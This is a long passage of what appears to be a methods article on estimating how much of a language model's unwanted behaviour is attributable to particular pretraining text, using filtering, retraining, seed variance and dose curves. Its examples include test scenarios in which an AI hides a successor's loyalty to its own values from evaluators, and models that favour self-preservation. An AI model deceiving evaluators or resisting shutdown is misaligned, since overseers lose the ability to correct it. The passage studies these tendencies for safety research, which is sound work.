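| Not flagged | 2 | 982 | 984 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The filter removes 1.6% of the corpus, including four fifths of a source that makes up 1% of it. If the developer fills the gap with second copies of unflagged text, as Tice and colleagues did, the copies include some of the source text that the filter missed, which raises the dose from 0.2% to 0.203%. The "unexposed" model has still trained on about two billion tokens of the source.

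The table also shows how to estimate the true share when only the flagged share is known. The estimate is the flagged share times precision divided by recall, or 1.6% × 0.5 / 0.8 = 1%.

The share needs a similar correction. In the earlier invented example, the rates were 45 in 100 with the source and 36 without it, a true share of 20%. If the effect is proportional to the dose, removing 80% of the source lowers the rate by 80% of the nine points, to 37.8. The observed share is then 7.2/45, or 16%. Dividing by the recall gives back the 20%:

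corrected share = observed share / recall

With the second copies included, the divisor would be 0.797 instead of 0.8, which makes almost no difference here.

This correction assumes that the eight billion tokens of other text had no effect on the behaviour, and that the source's effect is proportional to how much of it the model saw. If removing the other text lowered the rate by one more point, the observed share would be 18.2% and the corrected share 22.8%, which is too high. A researcher can check a sample of the wrongly flagged documents to see whether they are likely to affect the behaviour. The second assumption can cause a larger error if it is wrong. If the first fifth of the source produces seven of the nine points, the filtered model still chooses the harmful action 43 times in 100. The observed share is then about 4%, and dividing by 0.8 raises it only to 6%.

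Missed text is therefore usually the greater danger in an ablation. *Bayesian Estimation of Pneumonia Etiology* reports a similar result from simulated studies of infections. When a test missed some infections, the estimated attributable fraction was too low. When it missed none and the researchers analysed each germ separately, the estimates were unbiased despite some false positives. This supports Tice and colleagues' decision to prioritise recall over precision.

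Recall is also harder to measure. A researcher can estimate precision by reading a few hundred flagged documents, but estimating recall requires finding what the filter missed. In the table, only 0.2% of the unflagged text belongs to the source, so if the documents are of similar length, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged documents would contain about two from the source. Tice and colleagues instead collected 529 documents, mainly from places likely to contain AI text, and labelled 230 of them as portraying AI or other intelligent non-human entities in conflict with humans. Their blocklist caught all 230, but they had designed it to do so, so the result can't show how much it would miss among documents they hadn't seen.

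### When labelling errors exaggerate the effect

Epidemiologists call an error in labelling exposure non-differential if it is equally likely for people with and without the disease. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* (Cooper, Powers and colleagues, 2026) explains that such errors pull an estimated effect towards zero on average, because they mix the exposed and unexposed groups. For example, in a study of smoking and death rates, non-smokers mislabelled as smokers lower the smoking group's death rate, and smokers mislabelled as non-smokers raise the non-smoking group's.

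The same thing can happen within a single model. Suppose a source covers 1% of topics, and the model shows an unwanted behaviour on 45% of prompts about those topics and 36% of prompts about the rest, which are otherwise alike. If a researcher finds the covered topics using a filter with 80% recall and 50% precision, half of the flagged topics aren't covered by the source. The measured rates are then 40.5% for flagged topics and 36.0% for unflagged ones, giving a share of 11% instead of 20%. False positives cause nearly all of this error. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* derives the same pattern for vaccine studies, where wrongly recording unvaccinated people as vaccinated matters most when few people are vaccinated.

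Comparing whole corpora can reverse the bias. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* (Webster, 2007) describes two groups of people in which the exposed have a risk of 0.8 and the unexposed 0.1, a true difference of 0.7. When a fifth of the exposed and a fifth of the unexposed are mislabelled, the measured difference between individuals in the first group falls to 0.31. But the line through the two groups' average exposures and average risks steepens to a slope of 1.17, because the errors bring the groups' measured exposures closer together without changing their risks. The errors divide the true slope by sensitivity + specificity − 1, where sensitivity is another name for recall and specificity is the proportion of unexposed people correctly labelled.

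Now suppose two developers' corpora contain 1% and 2% of the source, and their models' behaviour rates are 45% and 54%, with no other differences that matter. The filter flags 1.6% of the first corpus and 2.4% of the second. A researcher who draws a straight line through these points and extends it to zero flagged text gets a rate of about 27%, well below the true rate of 36% without the source. The line reaches the true rate at about 0.8% flagged text, because the filter would flag that much of a corpus that had none of the source.

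The next table compares the results. In all of these invented cases the true share is 20%, and the filter is the same.

| Comparison | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Retraining without the flagged text | 16% |
| Flagged and unflagged topics within one model | 11% |
| Two corpora, with a line extended to zero flagged text | 40% |

Random errors in the labels are therefore not enough reason to treat a share as a minimum. According to *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, it is a common misconception that such errors always push estimates towards zero. Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018), in *Random measurement error*, show that random errors can lead to overestimates when they affect a confounder, whether or not they also affect the exposure. Cooper and colleagues add the case where errors in the exposure and the outcome depend on each other, for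 example because people report both in one questionnaire. A language-model judge that both labels the corpus and grades the responses could create this problem. If it treats every mention of the military as threatening, it will find threatening text and threatening answers on the same topics.

Errors can also be differential, meaning that they depend on the outcome. This would happen if a researcher searched the corpus more thoroughly for topics on which the model had already behaved badly. Such errors can make the estimated share too high or too low.

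Better labels can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Cooper and colleagues describe a study of silica dust and lupus in which standard codes for industry and occupation gave a relative risk of 0.4, which would suggest that silica protects people. Detailed histories of the tasks each person had done gave a relative risk of 2.9. Labelling text by website has a similar weakness to labelling people by industry, because exposure depends on what each page contains.

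### Copies in the rest of the corpus

Removing a website from a corpus doesn't remove everything that came from it, because other sites may carry near-copies of its pages, quote them or paraphrase them. Deduplication helps with the near-copies, but if the one copy a developer keeps of a page came from another site, removing the original site has no effect on that page. To find exact quotations, a researcher can search the remaining corpus for long runs of words that also occur in the source. Finding paraphrases requires comparing meaning, usually with a classifier or a judge, and some will still be missed. When Graf and colleagues used a language model to rewrite documents containing claims they had planted, about two thirds of the claims survived. Developers who train on rewritten web text could therefore pass on a source's claims in wording that a search for quotations would miss.

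Whether copies of the source's text on other sites should count as part of the source depends on the question. If a developer wants to know what would happen if it blocked a forum, the copies should stay in the corpus, because blocking the forum wouldn't remove them. Estimating what would have happened if the forum had never existed requires removing them too. If the forum supplies 10 billion tokens and copies elsewhere add 3 billion, the forum's own pages make up 77% of the total. If the effect is proportional to dose and copies count as much as originals, and the forum's pages account for 10% of a behaviour, then all text that originated there accounts for 13%.

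### When the corpus is secret

When a developer keeps its corpus secret, outsiders can use an open corpus as a stand-in to test a filter, estimate how common a source is on the public web, or train small models with and without the source. But Matlin and colleagues caution that such proxies may differ from the real training data.

Wettig and colleagues compared what two publicly available quality filters would keep from the same 200 billion tokens of web text. Entertainment pages, which include pages about films, made up 8.1% of the original text, 1.6% of what the first filter kept and 8.8% of what the second kept. Science & Technology pages rose from 4.1% to 15.8% with the first filter and to 8.4% with the second. An outsider who doesn't know which filter a developer used could therefore misjudge a model's exposure to film pages by a factor of five. Licensed books, synthetic text and the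 developer's choice of what to repeat add further uncertainty.

A filter's measured precision doesn't transfer from one corpus to another either. If the filter in the worked example kept the same recall and false-alarm rate in a corpus where the source made up 0.1% instead of 1%, its precision would fall from 50% to 9%.

Using the open corpus's figure for a closed model resembles Berkson error, which arises when epidemiologists assign each person the average exposure of their group. Cooper and colleagues note that this error makes estimates less precise but doesn't bias them if the relationship between exposure and outcome is linear and the true values vary randomly around the average. There is little reason to expect closed corpora to vary randomly around an open one, because developers may all filter out the same kinds of text. It is better to calculate the dose in several open corpora,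 with several plausible filters, and report the range.

Even an accurate estimate of the dose wouldn't give the closed model's attributable fraction, because only the developer can repeat the original training without the source. An outsider can retrain an open model and estimate the fraction for that model, but applying it to the closed model assumes that the fraction doesn't depend on the rest of the corpus, the model's size or the training recipe.

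## Retraining the model without the source

Once a researcher has decided which share to estimate and has found the source's text, the most direct next step is to train the model again without it. The full procedure is:

1. Fix the recipe. Both groups of models need the same size, number of tokens, learning rates and later training stages.
2. Remove the flagged text from every training stage that the claim covers.
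3. Choose text to replace it, so that the total number of tokens stays the same.
4. Train models with and without the source, using several seeds for each.
5. Test all the models on prompts that someone wrote without consulting the filter or the source.
6. Calculate the attributable fraction from the average rates, and an interval from how much the runs differ.

*DataDecide* (2025) points out that released models differ in data, optimiser and design all at once, so they are a poor substitute for new training runs. The prompts also need to be independent of the word list. If both come from the same texts, they will concentrate on the same topics, and the estimated share will be right for those prompts but probably too high for the behaviour in general.

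### Training without the text about AI

Tice and colleagues followed most of this procedure for text about AI. Each run took about 20,000 processor-hours on H100 AI chips, and they put the cost at about $35,000, including post-training. They trained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the test format.

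The blocklist had 685 terms. Of these, 221 could each flag a document on their own, and the rest counted only in pairs. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Second copies of other documents replaced the flagged ones, so the 500 billion tokens used in pretraining included 453.5 billion tokens of distinct text.

The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write the test questions based on texts about AI safety. In one question, an AI system designing its own successor can either make it faithful to the developers' specification or make it loyal to the system's own values and hide this from evaluators. Each model answered every question in eight formats (four wordings, each with the two answers in both orders), and the reported rate is the average.

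Without the AI text, harmful choices fell from 45% to 31% on the questions based on articles and podcasts, and from 40% to 22% on the textbook questions. These relative drops are the shares of 31% and 45% calculated earlier. They apply to the models before post-training, which narrowed the gap.

### What the filter removed and what replaced it

The calculated shares apply to everything the filter removed, and the filter removed discussion of AI in general. Most flagged documents did mention an intelligent entity alongside a negative word, but technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" dominate the 20 most common triggers.

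Another result from Tice and colleagues suggests that stories of misbehaving AI don't explain the whole effect. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly raised the rate of harmful choices to 51% on the article questions but left it at 40% on the textbook questions. Removing the AI text had lowered the textbook rate by 18 points, so if stories of misbehaviour were the main cause, adding more of them should have raised it. This isn't conclusive, because the researchers wrote the documents around the article scenarios, and the ordinary corpus may already contain so much text of this kind that more has little effect. To settle this, researchers would have to train two more models, one without the negative documents and one without the neutral ones.

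The replacement text is another complication. Tice and colleagues drew it at random from the remaining documents, and because the blocklist had caught many technical pages, the filtered model trained on less technical text of all kinds. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to limit this problem in one of the models they trained without biology relevant to weapons. To keep the proportion of scientific text in that model's midtraining data about the same, they replaced the removed documents with others that contained suspicious keywords but that a classifier had labelled harmless. But in the much larger pretraining corpus, they removed every flagged document and made up the number of tokens by repeating a little of the remaining text.

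Replacement text can also affect the test score directly. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on rewritten documents full of false biology. Filtered models often scored higher on biology questions as a result, although the researchers had expected scores to fall further. They suspect that text in the style of biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

A control run would reveal such side effects. The researcher removes an equally large set of technical documents that don't mention AI, replaces them in the same way, and checks whether the rate of harmful choices changes. Tice and colleagues didn't train such a model, but they did test general ability. After post-training, the filtered and unfiltered models averaged 48% and 49% on seven standard tests, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the difference in their rates of harmful choices.

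Two other features of the design weaken the comparison. First, Tice and colleagues built the unfiltered model from a pretrained model in *Deep Ignorance* and ran only the midtraining themselves. They kept nearly all the same settings, but any unnoticed difference between the two projects would look like an effect of the text. Second, many of the questions came from the blogs of Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and both names are on the filter's blocklist. The questions therefore cover topics on which the filtered model had seen unusually little text, and the share could be smaller for other kinds of harmful behaviour.

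### Guessing between two options

Each question appears in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would pick the harmful action half the time, as would a model that guessed at random. Both models in the comparison scored below 50%, so neither preferred the harmful action overall, and an unknown part of the 45% comes from guessing.

Guessing can bias the share in either direction. Suppose both models guess in 40% of the scenarios, which adds 20 percentage points to each model's rate of harmful choices. Subtracting those leaves 24.7 points with the AI text and 10.9 without it, so the share among choices that aren't guesses is 56%. But if the unfiltered model guesses in 60% of scenarios and the filtered one in 40%, 14.7 and 10.9 points remain, and the share is only 26%. There is some reason to worry about the second case, since the unfiltered model's answers depended most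 on the order of the options.

The questions seem clear enough. When Tice and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.2, a much more capable model from OpenAI, it chose the harmful action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Small models can also score well above 50%. One version that received the documents about misbehaving AI at the very end of its training reached 73.5% on the article questions. A researcher could estimate how often each model guesses by adding questions in the same format that have obvious answers and are unrelated to AI.

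### The interval around a share

Tice and colleagues report a standard error of one or two points for each rate, which covers only the variation among the eight question formats. They trained one model per condition because repeats were too expensive, so the experiment can't show how much the rates would change with another seed.

We can still calculate how wide the interval would be for an assumed amount of variation. Let R₁ be the average rate with the source, R₀ the average rate without it, s the standard deviation between runs of one recipe, and n the number of runs in each group. If the true share is a, then R₀ − (1 − a)R₁ should be zero apart from chance. The 95% interval contains every value of a for which

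|R₀ − (1 − a)R₁| ≤ 1.96 × s × √((1 + (1 − a)²)/n)

This is Fieller's method, a standard way to get an interval for a ratio of two uncertain numbers. The table shows this method applied to the article questions, where the rates are 44.7% and 30.9% and the share is 31%.

| Assumed standard deviation between runs | Interval with one run per group | Interval with five runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25% to 36% | 28% to 33% |
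| 2 points | 20% to 41% | 26% to 36% |
| 4 points | 7% to 50% | 21% to 40% |

A standard deviation of two points therefore gives an interval of about 20% to 41% for the actual experiment, and 33% to 56% for the textbook questions. The interval for the article questions would include zero only if the standard deviation were about five points or more, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

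The five-run column assumes that the researcher knows the standard deviation. If the researcher has to estimate it from the same ten runs, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.31, and the interval widens slightly from 26% to 36% to 25% to 36%. With three runs per group, the multiplier is 2.78. Ten runs at Tice and colleagues' prices would cost about $350,000.

### How much runs of one recipe differ

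Two points is a fairly cautious assumption by the standards of ordinary ability tests. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, changing only the random starting values of the parameters. At the end of training, the standard deviation between models ranged from 0.12 points on HellaSwag, a common-sense test with about 10,000 questions, to 2.04 points on COPA, which has only 100. Changing the order of the training data as well could increase the variation.

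Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, changed both. They compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent, but two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, were outliers with sudden jumps in training error. Researchers with only one run per group could not tell if one of their models was such an outlier. Individual answers varied more than averages did. Two runs of the same recipe typically scored about 0.5 for agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

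Tice and colleagues cite *PolyPythias* as a sign that training is stable across seeds. That evidence is of limited use for their experiment, since their models are 17 times as large as the largest in *PolyPythias*. Harmful choices are also more like the study's measures of gender bias than its ability tests, and the bias measures varied a lot between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this variation mainly to unreliable tests, but noise from a poor test widens the interval around an estimated share just as much as real differences between runs would.

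Variation between seeds can reverse the sign of a small effect. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* describes models with 3 billion parameters, some of which were first trained on artificial sequences. This extra training changed scores on a grammar test by −0.3 points with one seed and +0.9 with another. Average scores on other tasks were much steadier, at 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across three seeds for the models without the extra training.

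Researchers can't estimate the variation between training runs from the number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses a test of 1,000 questions, for which the usual calculation gives a margin of error of ±3.4 points, but results varied about twice that much between repeated training runs. Those runs fine-tuned an existing model, so the figure may not apply to pretraining, but it shows why researchers should measure the variation for the behaviour they are studying.

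Repeating only the last part of training takes less compute and gives a rough estimate of the variation between runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that had finished 90% of its training and completed the last 10% three times, each on a separate set of data. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, though scores on one of the ten tests ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. Since the three models shared 90% of their training, this method probably understates the variation between full runs. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, midtraining makes up about 9% of the tokens, so repeating it ten times for one model would take slightly less compute than one full run.

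### Filtering out knowledge

Filtering affects a model's knowledge differently from its dispositions, such as a tendency to avoid shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models without text on the biology of dangerous viruses and related subjects. They used a language model to extract keywords from 24,453 documents on these subjects, then removed every training document that contained at least two of the keywords. This removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged midtraining documents and removed only about half of them.

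On questions about this biology, the filtered models did no better than chance when the researchers scored the probability of each answer separately instead of showing the model all the options together. Their scores on unrelated tests didn't fall. The filtered models still did poorly on the biology after the researchers trained them on it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safety methods applied after pretraining had failed at least ten times sooner. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, whereas the other methods had only suppressed it.

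Shares of knowledge need a correction for guessing. Suppose a model answers half of a set of four-option questions correctly with the source and a quarter without it. The ordinary share is 50%, but a quarter is what guessing would give, so all of the model's knowledge is due to the source. If g is the score from guessing, the share of the knowledge is

(R₁ − R₀) / (R₁ − g)

The value of g needs measuring. On the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The correction doesn't work for the AI scenarios, where g is 50% and both rates are below that.

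With this correction, a filter that brings a model down to chance accounts for all of its measured knowledge. The corresponding filter for text about AI accounted for about a third to a half of the harmful choices. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that such differences arise because precise facts appear in only a small part of the corpus, while a disposition doesn't depend on precise knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text. A model that never trained on virology papers is unlikely to learn laboratory methods from novels, but it could learn to favour self-preservation from almost any writing about people. They also cite studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour.

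Even a 100% share for knowledge depends on how the model is tested. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models scored well, so the pretraining text was necessary only for answering from memory.

### Rerunning one stretch of training

A researcher who wants to know what a model learned during a short part of its training can avoid a full run. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, start from a saved copy of a partly trained model, change the documents that come next, and repeat that stretch of training. They used OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because the method requires saved copies from throughout training, the internal state of the training algorithm, and the exact order of the data. For the 7-billion-parameter version, they repeated only 150 steps, compared with about 119,000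 in Tice and colleagues' pretraining.

Their first case study concerned simple facts, such as the capital of France. They picked facts that the model had just learned and replaced the recent documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, for example "France" and "Paris". This changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents, depending on the model and the stretch of training. Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above what the model would get by always giving the most common answer for each type of fact. Replacing every document that mentioned either half eliminated the learning, but meant changing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Documents that mention both halves therefore explain part of what the model learned in that stretch. The rest may come from earlier text, or from links across several documents.

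Another case study used exam-style questions. For each question, the researchers searched the data by keywords or by similarity of meaning and replaced the 1,000 best-matching documents. The table gives the proportion of correct answers and the shares calculated from it.

| Test and model size | Unchanged data | Keyword matches replaced | Share | Similar documents replaced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
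| MMLU, 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 15% | 86.0% | 4% |
| MMLU, 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 45% | 57.1% | 33% |
| OpenBookQA, 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 21% | 78.0% | 12% |
| OpenBookQA, 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 16% | 70.0% | 10% |
| SciQ, 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 46% | 59.4% | 34% |
| SciQ, 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 37% | 55.0% | 32% |

Nadkarni and colleagues selected questions that the original model had just learned to answer, so its score on them was 100% by definition. When they repeated that stretch of training with the same data in the same order, the score was only 78% to 90% (the column for unchanged data). They attribute this to noise from splitting the calculations across many processors. Comparing the edited run with the original model would count this noise as an effect of the text, raising the share for MMLU in the smaller model from 15% to 24%. Nadkarni and colleagues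 avoided this by repeating every condition, edited or not, three to five times.

The shares also depend on how well the search worked. GPT-5 judged that only 10% to 61% of the best matches contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method. Keyword search found relevant documents more often than semantic search, and replacing its matches had a larger effect in all six rows.

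The method can also test whether a bias comes from particular pretraining text. Nadkarni and colleagues used sentences that mention two professions and a pronoun, and the model had to identify who the pronoun refers to. In one example, a developer argues with a designer "because she did not like the design". They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a gender stereotype and sentences that go against it. They then found documents that mentioned the stereotyped professions and changed the pronouns to the other gender. This affected 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but at most 0.7% of the tokens. The bias fell in both model sizes, for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions, and it fell more in the smaller model.

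Such a light edit leaves the topics and style of the corpus almost unchanged, so it avoids many of the problems with replacing whole documents. But it measures a slightly different effect from removal. Swapping "he" for "she" in text about developers replaces the stereotype with its opposite, so the share of the behaviour attributed to the source would probably be larger than if the replacement text were neutral. The groups of test sentences were also small, with 18 to 91 pairs each.

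All these results cover only one early stretch of training. A model that misses a fact in that stretch may well learn it later, so the share for the finished model could be close to zero. To estimate that share, a researcher would also have to remove the matching documents from the rest of the run, which would use most of the compute that the shorter run saved.

### When a small model can stand in for a large one

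Training a smaller model also saves money, and developers have long done this when choosing data. *Dolma* (2024), which introduced an open corpus of three trillion tokens, tested its filtering decisions on a model with 1.2 billion parameters and stopped each run at 150 billion tokens.

Small models can be good at showing which data is better for training a larger one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used models with as few as 125 million parameters to select training data for a model with 760 million. The selected data beat a random selection whatever the size of the small model, and the benefit began to shrink only when the small model's compute fell to about a quarter of the large one's. *DataDecide* measures how often results from small models correctly predict which of two corpora will be better at a larger scale. The compute needed for a reliable prediction varied greatly between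 tasks. For the same compute, none of the eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several model sizes did better than ranking the corpora at one small size.

A small model can rank two corpora correctly even if it badly misjudges the difference between them, but an attributable fraction depends on the size of that difference. In Nadkarni and colleagues' results, replacing the keyword matches for MMLU gave an attributable fraction of 15% in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. Some of this gap may be because the questions and training steps also differed between the two models.

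A stand-in must also be large enough to show the behaviour. On several of the harder tests in *PolyPythias*, every model up to 410 million parameters scored no better than chance, so removing any source would have appeared to have no effect. Changing the format of a test can help. Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models were at chance on the standard version of MMLU, in which a model gives the letter of the right answer. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the answers' text, the models scored 37%, and scores varied much less between runs. But the share then describes behaviour in the new format, so the large model would have to be tested in that format too.

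Small models are most useful for preparing a large experiment. A researcher can use them to compare replacement texts, look for side effects of the filter, and get a first estimate of the variation between seeds. A share estimated in small models is worth applying to a larger model only if it has stayed roughly constant across several sizes, with more than one seed at each. The same caution applies to extending results from Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models to the larger assistants that most people use. Tice and colleagues chose simple two-option questions partly because models of this size can't carry out the long tasks in which a harmful choice would do real damage.

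## How the behaviour changes with the amount of the source

The shares calculated so far come from comparing a model trained on all of a source with one trained on none of it, or on as little as a filter could leave. Developers often consider a smaller change, such as halving a forum's text to keep some of whatever is useful in it, and a filter that uses little compute may remove only part of the source anyway. They can't infer the effect of a partial cut from these comparisons, because the behaviour may not rise in proportion to the amount of the source.

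Epidemiologists measure the effect of a partial change with the generalised impact fraction, which compares the present exposure with any lower one. For smoking, it could be the proportion of lung cancer deaths that would disappear if every smoker halved the number of cigarettes. For a single model, let R(d) be the behaviour rate when the source has dose d. The fraction for a cut from d to d′ is

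(R(d) − R(d′)) / R(d)

When d′ = 0, this is the attributable fraction. The table shows possible effects of halving the dose in the earlier invented example, where the rates were 45 in 100 with the source and 36 in 100 without it.

| How the rate depends on the dose | Rate at half the dose | Generalised impact fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | 40.5 in 100 | 10% |
| Rises early, then flattens (saturation) | 44 in 100 | 2% |
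| Rises only at some dose above half (threshold) | 36 in 100 | 20% |
| Falls at first, then rises (reversal) | 33 in 100 | 27% |

The attributable fraction is 20% in every row, so comparing one model at the full dose with one at zero can't distinguish the rows. Tice and colleagues' comparison of filtered and unfiltered AI text has only these two doses, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of removing half of the flagged text.

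### Unsafe images at four doses

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller dose curve, for image generation. The researchers repeatedly trained a text-to-image model with 1.2 billion parameters, changing only the training images. Their main corpus had 7.94 million images, all made by other image generators. A classifier flagged 1.2% of them as unsafe, in nine categories such as violence, nudity and weapons. They trained one model on this corpus as it was and one without the flagged images. For two more, they added copies of the flagged images until these made up 5% and 9.6% of the corpus. Each model then produced 10,000 images for a classifier to judge.

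The first two columns below are published results, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs | Attributable fraction | Impact fraction for a cut from 9.6% to this dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | – | 37% |
| 1.2% (as collected) | 20.6% | 19% | 22% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 35% | 3% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 37% | 0% |

At the natural dose of 1.2%, about 19% of the unsafe outputs are due to the unsafe training images. At 9.6%, the rate of unsafe outputs is 9.8 percentage points higher than in the model trained with no flagged images. Reducing the dose from 9.6% to 5% removes almost half of it but lowers the rate by only 0.9 points, compared with 4.7 if the effect were proportional. The 0.9-point drop could be chance, since each rate has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the number of images alone. Removing the last 1.2% lowers the rate by 4 points.

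Friedrich and colleagues summarise the results with a Hill curve, a formula often used for the effects of drugs:

q(p) = q₀ + E × pⁿ / (Kⁿ + pⁿ)

Here p is the proportion of unsafe training images and q is the proportion of unsafe outputs. The fitted values are 16.6% for q₀, the rate at zero dose, and 10.6 percentage points for E, the most that unsafe images can add, so the curve levels off at about 27%. K, the dose that produces half the maximum effect, is 1.2%, and n, which controls the steepness, is 1.16. The curve fits the seven models in the main experiment well (R² = 0.94), but they cover only four different doses and the formula has four adjustable numbers, so the good fit is weak evidence about what happens between those doses.

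An extra model trained at a dose of 0.6% shows directly what halving the natural dose does. On a subset of 4,000 prompts, the unsafe rate was 15.6% with no unsafe images, 18.4% at a dose of 0.6% and 20.0% at the natural dose of 1.2%. Halving the dose therefore has an impact fraction of 8%, compared with 22% for removing all the unsafe images. Removing half the images gave a little over a third of the benefit of removing them all, but each rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a straight line would also fit.

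### How comparable the models are

Unlike the others, the models with 5% and 9.6% unsafe images get their extra unsafe images from copies of the same 96,000. The researchers drew equal numbers of copies from all nine categories, which changed the mix. Self-harm supplied only 0.2% of the original unsafe images, so at the highest dose each of those pictures appears several hundred times in the corpus, while weapons fall from 37.5% of the unsafe images to about 14%. The curve could therefore flatten at the top because repeated images add little, even if new unsafe images would still have an effect.

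A fifth model helps to separate these explanations. Friedrich and colleagues trained it on a corpus of one million images that included all 96,000 unsafe ones, which also gives 9.6% but keeps the original mix of categories. Its unsafe rate was 26.2%, almost the same as the 26.4% with copies, so the change in the mix probably made little difference overall. Repetition is harder to rule out. Every main run processed 25.6 million images, so both models were trained on each unsafe image about 26 times, compared with about three times at the natural dose. A corpus with 9.6% unsafe images, all different, might produce a higher rate.

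The researchers also trained five models with different seeds at each of the two lowest doses. The average rates were 17.7% without unsafe images and 21.8% at the natural dose, which again gives a share of 19%. But the rates for the five models trained without unsafe images ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, and an interval for the share based on the spread among runs is about 7% to 30%. Friedrich and colleagues report narrower intervals for the two rates because they treat 25 measurements from five models as independent. Even the wider interval is rough. For each dose, the first row and first column of the published table contain the same five numbers, which looks like a copying error.

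### Which prompts and which images

The excess appeared only for adversarial prompts, those written to get an unsafe picture, which made up 9,000 of the 10,000 prompts. The unsafe rate on these prompts rose from 18.3% with no unsafe training images to 22.8% at the natural dose and 29.2% at the highest. The rate on the 1,000 ordinary prompts stayed around 1% at every dose. The 19% share therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts. If only 1% of prompts were adversarial and the rate on ordinary prompts were 1% with or without the unsafe training images, the share would fall to about 4%.

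The kind of unsafe image also matters. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, but generated pictures of weapons account for only 0.8 points of the 4.1-point rise (before rounding) between zero and the natural dose. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounts for 1.8 points. Sexual content added as much as weapons did, with little more than a third as many training images. A filter that halved the number of unsafe images by removing mostly weapons would therefore probably reduce unsafe outputs less than one that halved it by removing mostly nudity. This assumes that each kind of training image mainly affects outputs of the same kind. Friedrich and colleagues didn't remove one category at a time to test this.

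### The floor and the denominator

The model produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time even when its corpus contained no flagged images. The classifier may have missed some unsafe images, so Friedrich and colleagues built a stricter corpus, keeping only images that four classifiers all labelled safe. This discarded another 14.7% of the images, but the unsafe rate fell only to 13.6%. They suspect that the model can combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture, for example knives and people into a stabbing.

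The denominator of the attributable fraction should include this floor, because most of the pictures in it are real cases of the behaviour, unlike lucky guesses on a knowledge test. Subtracting them would turn "19% of unsafe outputs" into "100% of the unsafe outputs that unsafe images caused", which is true of any source. Individual pictures also can't be sorted into those that unsafe images caused and those that would have appeared anyway. When the researchers ran 256 of the prompts 16 times each through a model trained on no flagged images, 40% of the prompts gave an unsafe picture on some attempts and not on others.

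The share's denominator includes the floor, so a change elsewhere in the system can alter the share. Friedrich and colleagues replaced the text encoder, the component that converts a prompt into numbers, with one designed to suppress unsafe meanings. The rates fell to 9.6% without unsafe images and 13.0% at the natural dose. The unsafe images added 3.4 points instead of 4, but their share rose from 19% to 26%.

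The choice of floor changes the share too. With the stricter corpus as the floor, the share at the natural dose is (20.6 − 13.6)/20.6, or 34%. This is the share for a larger source, which includes every image that any of the four classifiers flagged. One classifier accounted for nearly all of the additional removals. The researchers also trained a model on 1.5 million real photographs with the flagged ones removed, and it produced unsafe pictures 23.1% of the time. Using that rate as the floor would give a share of −12%, but the comparison would mix the effect of unsafe images with the effect of switching from synthetic pictures to photographs.

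### Proportion or count

A dose can be a proportion of the corpus or a number of documents. The two rise and fall together in a corpus of fixed size, but the same number of documents is a smaller proportion of a larger corpus. Friedrich and colleagues varied the two independently.

| Training images | Unsafe images | Proportion | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
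| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

Cutting the number of unsafe images to an eighth while keeping their proportion the same made no statistically significant difference. Putting the same 96,000 images into a smaller corpus raised the rate by 5.6 points. The smallest corpus gave a higher result than the others at 1.2%, which the researchers attribute to its lack of variety.

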